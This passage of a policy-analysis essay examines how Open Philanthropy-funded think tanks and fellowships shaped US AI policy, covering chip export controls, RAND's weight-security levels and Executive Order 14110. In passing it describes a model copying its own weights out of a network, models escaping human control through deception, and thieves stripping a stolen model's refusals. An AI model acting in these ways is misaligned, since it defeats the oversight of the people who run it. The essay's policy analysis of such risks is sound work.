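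Horizon's funding can be only partly traced to its original donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers, based on tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. The next two largest grantmakers, the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million), manage money for other donors, whom the filings don't identify. Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND came through the National Philanthropic Trust, so some of this money may also have come from Moskovitz and Tuna. If all of it did, they supplied at least 86 percent of the total.

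Zwetsloot has said that Open Philanthropy was always meant to be one of several funders. The others include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, and Horizon takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its donors span the ideological spectrum, which can be true even if one couple provides most of the money. The filings end in 2024, so they don't show who is paying for the much larger 2026 group.

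### Loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits for jobs that need specialized knowledge. The university or nonprofit remains the employer and usually keeps paying the salary and benefits. The agency may reimburse all, some or none of this, depending on the agreement.

The Act treats people on loan as agency employees under the main federal conflict-of-interest statutes. One of those statutes generally bars officials from working on matters in which they or their outside employer have a financial interest. It does not cover the interests of the employer's donors. A researcher on loan from Georgetown would normally have to stay out of a decision about a grant to Georgetown, but could work on a policy affecting a company in which CSET's main donor had invested.

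Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and reported in April 2026 show how one loan worked. While Matheny was at the White House, he used the IPA to bring in Ben Buchanan, who was then running CSET's CyberAI project, to help with AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

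This evidence suggests that taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for Buchanan's time in the White House. Open Philanthropy had earlier funded the center where he and Matheny worked together. Matheny already knew Buchanan, so he would not have needed a donor's suggestion to hire him. By contrast, Horizon pays the salaries of its fellows in agencies, partly with Open Philanthropy's money.

Senator Cruz objected to such loans in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He thought it reasonable to worry that AI fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". The Washington Examiner cited Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic and Buchanan's work on restricting chip exports to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

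Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship, followed every legal and ethics rule, and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Congress passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had used it to hire AI experts too. He said he had worked his whole career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe.

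The Washington Examiner presented no evidence of instructions from a donor, and it acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan's reply is therefore a fairly good answer to the charge that he was serving Open Philanthropy, but it does not settle whether the White House would have chosen a different adviser, with different priorities, if Open Philanthropy had not funded CSET.

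### Older fellowships

Outside organizations paid for fellows in Washington long before Horizon existed. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, and scientific societies sponsor many of them. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation brings health professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. Travis Moore, a former aide to a Democratic House member, had struggled to find experts on technology, so he founded TechCongress on the same model.

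TechCongress had placed 140 people by February 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Its latest group has 15 fellows, whose subjects include AI, data privacy, energy and export controls (TechCongress, *Where They're Serving*). Horizon's 2026 group is more than twice as large, but many Horizon fellows go to agencies and think tanks, whereas TechCongress works only with Congress.

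Fellows in both programs can shape policy on the industry they know. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow, hoped to work on consumer protection but went to the office of the Speaker of the House, where she helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. She later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department. Lars Erik Schonander joined from the Foundation for American Innovation because he found it odd to advise Congress without having worked there. Moore said two-thirds of his fellows go on to public service or nonprofits. Horizon's figure is higher, but it covers a smaller, more recent group and includes people who stayed at think tanks.

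When critics attacked Horizon's fellowship, Horizon and Open Philanthropy both compared it to those run by TechCongress and AAAS. The comparison shows that Congress has long accepted outside pay for fellows, but not that the practice is free of conflicts. Scientific societies, for example, have an interest in research budgets, and some of their fellows presumably work for members who vote on those budgets.

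### The dispute over fellows in Congress

By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main partners on AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing regime for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported these details and drew two ethical objections from people who follow Congress.

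Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He thought Horizon's program broke this rule because of Open Philanthropy's links to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He suspected that paying fellows through Horizon was meant to hide where the money came from, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign policy experts for congressional offices through a foundation that looked independent.

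Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. Several offices said they controlled the fellows' work. Heinrich's spokesperson, for instance, said his fellow always worked under senior staff.

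The claim about placement seems sound because fellows and hosts choose each other, though Horizon's introductions must affect which offices fellows consider. The claim about screening is less convincing for the early program. In 2021 Open Philanthropy wanted to expand the community of people working on the parts of US policy that overlapped with its own "longtermism-motivated" work. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a moral priority. The organizers listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" among the main things they would look for. They advertised on a forum for effective altruists and assumed that readers knew what longtermism was.

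The eligibility language became milder over time. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the program was open to people who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. On its page for the 2023 group, the program asked for interest, experience or expertise relevant to the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society. By October 2023, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included the sentence about sharing Open Philanthropy's interests.

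Someone can share an interest in catastrophic risk and still think the risk is small, so the 2022 wording was not quite a test of belief. "Alignment" with a funder's priorities comes much closer to one. Zwetsloot's denial may well be accurate for Horizon as an independent organization, but it doesn't fit the published criteria for the first 15 fellows. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the funder had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it hosted the program. That could also be true, because consultants could have applied the criterion without the funder reading any applications. However, under the terms for the 2023 group, a placement could be extended only if Open Philanthropy agreed.

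The Washington Examiner reported that some fellows have published essays criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing burdensome regulation. These essays are better evidence that fellows' views vary than Horizon's assurances are, but they don't show how many fellows hold such views.

Stretton's rule would be hard to apply as he stated it. Open Philanthropy has an interest in most AI policy, so under the rule an AI specialist it funded could do almost nothing useful in a congressional office. A narrower rule might keep fellows away from bills that their funder supports or opposes. But outsiders could not check compliance with either rule, because offices don't always reveal what fellows do. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Two years later, Senator Jim Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether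 its Horizon fellow had worked on a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips.

Skaggs's demand for disclosure is easier to meet. Horizon already names its fellows and their hosts on its website, so it would mainly need to add who funds it and which bills the fellows work on. A member of Congress who knew both could decide how much weight to give a fellow's advice.

Congress could avoid much of the problem by paying for its own experts. Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped programs like his would one day be unnecessary. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute called privately funded fellowships broadly positive but asked why the legislature relied on them when it could hire people itself. A modern equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment might cost close to $100 million a year, according to one estimate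 in the article. As a smaller step, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting an AI fellow for his own staff, Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is...*. Moran appeared to be the first House member to hire someone directly to work only on AI.

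## Why misuse and competition framings suited these institutions

When a donor pays a security think tank to study AI, the staff mostly use methods they already know and write for officials they already advise. Those habits favored the misuse and competition framings over the accident framing, which had been central to Open Philanthropy's original concern. The same habits would probably have shaped the work no matter who paid for it.

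### Four features of security institutions

Security analysts study what adversaries want and what they can do. In the misuse framing the adversary is a criminal, a terrorist or a hostile state, and in the competition framing it is usually China. CSET's research on Chinese military contracts follows this pattern. According to CSET's *Letter from the Director*, its researchers first reported which suppliers appeared in the documents, and in 2026 they began publishing on what the army was trying to buy. An accident has no adversary to study, so researchers have to test AI systems or examine past failures. That work is closer to engineering than to intelligence analysis.

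The officials who read this work can use export controls, classification, intelligence gathering and deterrence against adversaries. None of these would stop an American company from deploying a system that fails. Testing standards, research funding and liability law might, but other agencies and the courts control most of those. The main exception is the military's own equipment, because the Pentagon can refuse to buy or use an AI system it considers unreliable.

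Security think tanks also already employed specialists in weapons, cyber operations and China, so they could start on misuse and competition without hiring many new people. RAND moved existing staff into the subject. In a RAND podcast (2026), Michael Mazarr said that he and several colleagues had joined its AI work about two and a half years earlier to contribute a background in national security and international relations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed in 2019 that people concerned with misuse looked to experts in fields such as biotechnology, which have long dealt with research that can also do harm, while those concerned with accidents looked to machine learning scientists and engineers. CSET did hire people with deep technical expertise, so the reliance on security specialists was a matter of proportion.

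Republicans and Democrats agree on China, so both parties listen to AI advice framed around it. According to a press release from the House China Committee (2025), its Republican chairman and its senior Democrat jointly asked the Commerce Department to expand the role of the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Proposals to regulate American developers have usually divided the parties more. An adviser who worries mainly about accidents therefore has a reason to raise China first with Congress.

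Governments seem to behave similarly. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, finds that all three talk about AI as a threat but respond through their existing institutions. If this is true of states, it is probably also largely true of think tanks that serve one state's security agencies.

### One theft in four framings

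A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which encode what it can do. Suppose someone steals a copy of the weights of one of the most capable American models and runs it abroad. A researcher would ask a different question about the theft under each framing, and would usually propose a different remedy.

| Framing | Research question | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | What failure let the weights out, and what might the copy do that nobody intends? | Testing, monitoring, reports of near misses, research on reliability |
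| Misuse | Who would steal the weights, how, and to do what harm? | Access controls, staff vetting, defenses matched to the attacker |
| Structural | Why do developers protect weights too little, and how does the prospect of theft change what rivals do? | Common standards, legal liability, agreements between states |
| Competition | How much of the American lead would China gain? | Counterintelligence, export controls, threats of retaliation |

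The accident could be as ordinary as an engineer leaving a second, less secure copy on the network. It could also happen after the theft. In a hypothetical scenario from Arnold and Toner's CSET brief on AI accidents, insurgents steal the source code of an Air Force targeting system and use it to design graphics that the system will always identify as enemy vehicles. They paint the graphics on school buses. Analysts trust the system's alerts and order strikes that kill 140 children. Arnold and Toner call this a failure of robustness, meaning that unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. They also describe failures of assurance, in which people can't adequately monitor or control a running system. A model copying its own weights out of the developer's network would be an example, and deterring thieves would not prevent it.

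A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit misuse by refusing dangerous requests and watching for suspicious users, but someone who steals the model's weights can remove its restrictions and use it in private.

In the structural framing, security is expensive and slows research, so a company that pays for it may lose ground to one that doesn't, while the public bears much of the harm from a theft. The Uber engineers who switched off their car's emergency brake faced similar pressure. The possibility of theft also affects governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think espionage could make any lead in AI short-lived. If they are right, winning a race is worth less than the racers suppose, but a government that expects its lead to be stolen might also hurry to use it.

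In the competition framing, the thief's identity matters most. The House committee wanted the AI Safety Institute to help companies prevent theft by China, and it worried about "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats the theft of model weights partly as a problem of deterrence. It recommends that think tanks or universities work out how the United States should respond to different hostile acts, such as theft, sabotage and the coercion of AI staff, so that the government can more easily adopt a formal policy. Only officials could lead the process of adopting one, but people who learn the subject now might be well placed for those government jobs later. Open Philanthropy had reasoned similarly when it funded CSET's launch.

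Better security for the weights would help in all four cases, which makes it an unusually easy cause for people with different worries to share. Their other remedies can conflict. For example, an agreement with China on AI safety is harder to negotiate while the United States is threatening to retaliate for Chinese spying, and a company that keeps every detail of its systems secret will be reluctant to tell others how those systems failed.

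### RAND's report on securing weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the Meselson Center, including Jeff Alstott, addresses this problem. In the report, RAND says that gifts from its supporters paid for the work but does not name the supporters. The acknowledgments list Jason Matheny and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky among those who helped with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking.

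The researchers focused on weights partly because stealing them saves a thief the expense of training a model. They cite estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Weights are also easier to protect than a model's design, which an engineer can memorize, because a leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage and few people need to read them directly.

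Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, according to their methods chapter (their conclusion gives 31). Fourteen were staff of leading AI companies and six were government security specialists. The researchers listed 38 methods of attack, from a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker control of a computer to bribery, getting a spy hired and armed break-ins. They used the experts' opinions to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. The security level designed for each class had to defend against every method for which that class scored above 1.

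| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Examples of added protections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic training |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | No weights on personal devices, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, a program against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
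| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four layers |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top secret material, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the last two. Some thought the protections at level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. The highest levels are therefore the researchers' compromise between conflicting opinions, and their protections also reduce companies' productivity the most.

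All five classes of attacker in RAND's report are people or organizations, so the report belongs mainly to the misuse framing. It doesn't include a model that tries to copy itself, but isolated storage and limits on outgoing data would hinder that too, because they work regardless of who or what does the copying. A funder worried about losing control of AI could therefore have welcomed the report even though it focuses on thieves.

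Competition with China is less prominent than a reader might expect from a security institution. The researchers mention the size of China's hacking workforce, but also American cyber operations and North Korea's spending, and their security levels apply to any hostile state. They advised companies and left government action for others to consider, but they concluded that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. That conclusion gives security agencies a role in protecting private companies' models, which suits RAND's clients, but it also follows from taking state hackers seriously.

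The report also makes a brief structural argument that companies, each deciding for itself which attackers to plan for, might make choices that serve their finances better than the public. A shared scale lets officials ask a company which level it has reached, but the levels are voluntary, so a company can still save money by choosing a low one. RAND did not say which models needed which level.

RAND has since extended this work from model weights to the techniques that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them. A researcher could give away some of these techniques in a short conversation. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the higher levels, this requires intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication,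 which are familiar practices in intelligence agencies. These practices could also make accidents harder to prevent, because outside researchers would know less about the systems they were checking. A company could still report some failures without revealing how its models work.

The security agencies may also be the first customers for the hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that it says developers could build with existing technology. The paper recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because its fixed software and limited connections make it unsuitable for most other uses.

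### How well the record fits

The House committee's letter supports the claim that arguments about misuse and competition won support more easily. The committee praised the AI Safety Institute's experience in testing and wanted it to examine advanced Chinese models, compare them with American ones, help companies prevent theft and prepare for developments in the competition with China. None of these tasks involved looking for accidents in American models. The committee also wrote of ensuring "enduring U.S. dominance in frontier AI development". Its press release does not mention a think tank, so the letter shows which argument appealed to the leaders of both parties but not where they got it. The letter also suggests how a safety body can survive in a competitive climate. Testers use much the same methods to find dangerous capabilities in Chinese and American models, so the institute could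 keep its staff and their skills while serving policymakers with different priorities.

The misuse framing also suited these institutions' work on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy paid CSET to study dual-use research in the biosciences, and RAND ran an experiment on whether AI helps people plan biological attacks. Security institutions had studied biological weapons for decades, so AI-assisted attacks were a new version of a problem their specialists already knew.

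CSET's accident papers don't fit as well. Arnold and Toner acknowledged the danger of misuse but argued that unintended disasters were just as urgent. Besides failures of robustness and assurance, they described failures of specification, in which a system pursues something slightly different from what its designers wanted. In one scenario, navigation apps direct drivers onto empty roads during a wildfire because the software favors light traffic without accounting for why the roads are empty. They thought accidents were more likely when systems are complex and fast, and under competitive pressure. They recommended sharing information about accidents and near misses, funding safety research, developing standards and tests, and cooperating across borders.

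Arnold and Toner also adapted the subject to their readers. In another scenario, an American missile defense system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for a missile launch and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders see the interceptors on radar, mistake them for an attack and retaliate. An official who had never thought about machine learning could understand the danger at once. According to CSET's *Algorithmic Warfare*, the magazine *National Defense* interviewed Toner about the brief, so the argument reached at least some of the defense audience. CSET returned to the subject in 2023 with a report on how to classify harm from AI, which its website lists beside the brief. Security institutions seem more willing to take up accidents that involve a weapon or could start a war than accidents in a hospital or a bank.

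RAND's recent work is a bigger problem for the claim. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) covers five security problems that AGI might cause. It gives reasons for both cooperation and competition on "wonder weapons", broad shifts in power, and instability. It gives reasons only for cooperation on the other two, which are that AI might help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction and "artificial entities with agency". The last of these is the closest of the five to a loss of control over AI, the danger that had worried Open Philanthropy most.

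They did not expect cooperation to come easily. Each government believes the other means it harm, and the main precedent they offered, a November 2024 agreement that humans should make decisions about using nuclear weapons, is modest. They also argued that cooperation would serve American interests. An official who wants to avoid a war that neither side intends can accept their argument without caring about AI risk in general.

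Frelinger and Mueller (2026) challenge the race more directly in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a lasting and overwhelming advantage, seriously endangers the United States. They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, so that it doesn't have to act in haste.

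The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. In a RAND podcast (2026), Mueller recalled that in the 1950s each superpower feared a surprise attack that would destroy its nuclear weapons. By the late 1960s, both had weapons likely to survive a first strike, so neither had to fire at the first alarm. Frelinger, who started at RAND as a nuclear analyst, said that the system had come to tolerate mistakes better. They compared developing AGI to taking a boat down unmapped rapids, where much of the task is staying afloat.

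This is close to Richard Danzig's argument that superiority is not the same as security, but it leaves out some of what had concerned Open Philanthropy. Frelinger and Mueller do not propose winning the race or slowing it, because they think governments have little control over the pace of the technology. Mueller said that they were mainly concerned with the geopolitical side of AI and that there were other reasons to worry about it. Their strategy is for surviving a dangerous period between states, and it does not cover how a company could prevent its model from doing something nobody intended.

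Other RAND researchers have taken related positions. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war against a country that seems close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But RAND does not have a single view. RAND and a university center commissioned the essays described in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), including one by Sarah Kreps on how speeding up AGI development could make the world more stable.

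Misuse and competition suited these institutions, but so did one kind of structural risk, because nuclear strategists have spent decades studying how weapons lead cautious governments to make dangerous decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked for social scientists and historians to study such problems, and RAND already employed such people. These RAND papers mostly examine relations between states rather than the pressures inside and between AI companies, which are closer to the causes of an ordinary accident.

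Donations may have made some of this work possible, since Mazarr's essay came from a project of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which donors help fund. But a handful of papers can't show how these institutions divided their effort. A paper that questions the race may also have fewer readers in government than one that helps officials compete in it.

### The argument over security language

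Scholars of international relations call the wider process securitization. In the theory Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out in 1998, an issue becomes a security issue when political actors persuade an audience that it threatens the existence of something valuable and so justifies extraordinary measures. Because the theory is about persuasion, it can apply to real threats as well as exaggerated ones. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) uses the term "referent object" for the thing under threat, such as a nation or a regime.

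By this definition, people who warned of an AI catastrophe were securitizing AI long before they said anything about China. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* treats talk of existential risk as a way to gain political attention, authority and resources. Open Philanthropy did not have to choose whether to use the language of security, but it mattered what that language was meant to protect. China is a possible partner if the danger is to humanity, but the threat if the danger is to American power. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, a paper for RAND, Cibralic (2026) tries to respect both concerns. National leaders have special duties to their own citizens and a general duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. Cibralic argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit the strategies a government may consider in pursuing its national interest.

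The case for security language is that it worked. Officials who would have ignored a warning about badly specified goals paid attention to stolen model weights and accidental missile launches, and the House committee wanted a bigger role for a government testing body. Muehlhauser's list of 2024 achievements includes chip export controls, which fitted this language well. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) similarly presents resilience and risk management as part of a competitive national strategy. An official who cares only about winning still has a reason to read it, and may take precautions they would otherwise have dismissed.

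The objection is that officials can accept the competitive half of such advice and ignore the rest. The year before CSET opened, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that both the rhetoric of a race and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could increase the risk of conflict.

Rendall and colleagues have updated that warning. They identify three dangers in racing to build AGI: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of AI altogether. War is a risk partly because governments can't measure an AI system's abilities as easily as they can count missiles, so each side may believe it would win, or fear that it is about to fall behind. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. On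 their account, talk of a race could help cause one, so an influential adviser who exaggerates China's ambitions would do harm even if the advice also includes sensible precautions.

AI companies have also used national security language for their own purposes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how thoroughly they adopted it when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the US-China race largely "a fiction" that Western companies and their allies promote to win investment and looser rules. In that account, the real race is mostly between American companies. If so, security language has helped the firms that Open Philanthropy wanted the government to watch more closely.

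That is a strong argument against the race narrative but a weaker one against the funded think tanks. Companies had their own reasons to talk about China, and politicians already saw it as a rival. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's paper shows that the race rhetoric was spreading before CSET existed. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AGI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. RAND has since published Frelinger and Mueller's argument against an all-out race.

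*High vs. Low AGI* attributes American measures such as visa limits on Chinese AI researchers to an existing, general sense of threat. European audiences have been more resistant, partly because European companies have had good experiences in Chinese markets. If the audience's existing views matter that much, the think tanks deserve less blame for the race and less credit for the attention AI risk received.

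They could still have intensified the race without starting it. Officials who feared China needed evidence about its technology and practical ways to slow its progress, and CSET was good at supplying both.

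## Two policies traced back to funded experts

CSET proposed export controls on chip technology for China almost three years before the US government imposed them in October 2022. RAND staff helped draft President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In both cases, it is easier to show that the funded experts took part than that they changed the outcome.

### What CSET recommended on chips

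Advanced AI systems need specialized chips that only a few companies can manufacture, using machines that even fewer companies can build. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), Saif Khan identified photolithography equipment, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon, as a key constraint on China. China needed it to make chips with features of 45 nanometers or less, and only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the essential machines. Khan, a CSET research fellow with a background in physics and intellectual property law, proposed that the countries involved coordinate their export controls.

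The following April, Khan and Flynn (2020) extended the argument to chipmaking equipment in general in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. China was investing tens of billions of dollars in chip factories. They thought that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all refused to sell it the specialized machines, China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced factories for the foreseeable future. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* acknowledged that equipment makers could lose Chinese revenue at first, but predicted their revenue would recover once the United States and its allies built new factories to meet world demand.

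CSET treated the chips themselves differently. Khan and Flynn wanted China to keep relying on democracies for the best chips, so that suppliers could refuse particular buyers or uses, such as weapons programs and surveillance. CSET therefore recommended only "targeted" controls on chips, to be arranged with South Korea and Taiwan. Khan told China Tech Threat, a website about the security risks of Chinese technology, that policymakers needed to understand both the rules and the technology to limit the side effects.

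By early 2021 CSET had papers that an official could use almost as a manual. CSET (2021) broke the supply chain into its parts and identified those that offered "potential targets for technology controls". A companion brief described current American policy, and others made recommendations. One of these, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, argued for control partly on safety grounds, saying that if allied democracies controlled advanced chip production, they could make sure that the technologies built on those chips were developed safely and ethically.

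### What the government did in October 2022

The Commerce Department's rule, issued on October 7, 2022, required exporters to get a license to send China the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them, and to supply equipment to Chinese factories making advanced chips. For logic chips, which perform calculations, "advanced" meant the 16- or 14-nanometer class or better. The rule also barred Americans from helping such factories without permission. CSIS (2025) describes the controls as a reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy.

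The equipment controls follow CSET's argument fairly closely, although the government set its limit well below Khan's 45 nanometers and so left China's older factories alone. The chip controls follow it much less closely, because CSET wanted to sell China most chips and refuse dangerous customers, while the government restricted the best AI chips for the whole country. A few months later, CNAS (2023) described this as a bet that damaging China's technology immediately was worth more than keeping leverage for later, which had been the main point of Khan and Flynn's paper.

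The government also departed from CSET's advice to work with the Netherlands and Japan by acting alone first and then having to persuade them to join. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, the plan could have backfired disastrously if companies in those countries had filled the gap left by the U.S. controls. Both governments agreed to join in late January 2023, forming the coalition CSET had recommended.

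The first version of the chip controls covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its computing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, slowed the connections and continued to sell to China. According to CSIS, the Commerce Department later concluded that the modified chips were nearly as good for training AI models. It closed the gap in October 2023. The episode suggests that the government still lacked technical expertise, or had not used what it had, even after several CSET alumni had joined it.

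### The people and the other forces

Matheny worked on technology and national security at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, so he was there while officials were developing the policy but left four months before the rule came out. Buchanan, whom he had brought in on loan from Georgetown, stayed. According to the Washington Examiner, the news outlet Semafor described Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports. Khan also worked at the National Security Council during Biden's presidency.

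It is therefore well documented that CSET published the analysis, that its former staff had relevant jobs and that one of them was closely involved. Their contribution to the decision is inferred. No public memo or draft shows an official taking a provision from a CSET paper, and the differences over chips suggest that somebody in the government overruled, or at least went beyond, CSET's proposals. The former CSET staff may themselves have changed their minds by then.

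The controls had plenty of other support. Before Khan's first paper appeared, the Trump administration had restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidized American chip factories, two months before the rule. The Atlantic Council (2023) places the rule in a steady series of measures against Chinese technology companies. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called export controls a "new strategic asset", and The Republic of Agora (2024) quotes him in explaining how common such controls had become.

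CSET now describes one of its papers, on the importance of AI chips, as "seminal", noting that it appeared a year before the pandemic put chip shortages on the front pages. The paper was early, and saying so is more careful than saying that it produced the controls.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. A president can't create new law by executive order, so Biden needed powers that Congress had already granted. He based the order's main requirement for AI companies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president authority over industry for national defense.

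The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The text in the Federal Register (2023) defines these as broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
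- finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks;
- escaping human control through deception.

The weapons and cyberattack examples fit the misuse framing, while the last is closer to the accident framing. Writing for CNAS in 2023, Paul Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative", though he thought existing models showed early signs of the abilities involved.

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies to report three kinds of information. The first was their training plans and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and held a model's weights and how they kept the weights secure. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the government wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to report any they had done on biological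 weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as adding two numbers). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster in one data center with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second and connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. A cluster running constantly at 10²⁰ operations a second would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model at the general threshold. Real training would take longer because clusters run below their theoretical maximum.

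Biden used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for cloud computing. He told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. This built on an order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services that Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. Part of section 4, which covers safety and security, therefore did not originate with RAND.

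### Alstott's recommendations and the order's text

On September 19, 2023, six weeks before the signing, Jeff Alstott of RAND testified to a Senate subcommittee. The other two witnesses were Gregory Allen of CSIS and Dewey Murdick of CSET (U.S. Senate, 2023). All three think tanks had received Open Philanthropy money for work on AI, although CSIS had received very little.

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) told the senators that existing AI models could already help terrorists and others outside governments carry out biological attacks. He wanted oversight at every stage, from hardware through training to release, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has posted it online. He made six recommendations, and Cruz later wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six".

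| Alstott's recommendation | Closest provision in the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Owners report clusters; cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models | Partial: no security standard for clusters and no checks on American customers |
| 2. Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must protect them from theft and leaks | Developers above 10²⁶ operations report what protection they have | Same threshold, weaker duty |
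| 3. Independent assessors examine these models before training, during it and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers report their own tests; agencies write guidelines and build testing tools | Weak: no independent assessment and no power to hold a model back |
| 4. Companies and agencies get a "safe harbor" for sharing safety problems | None in the section on safety and security | None |
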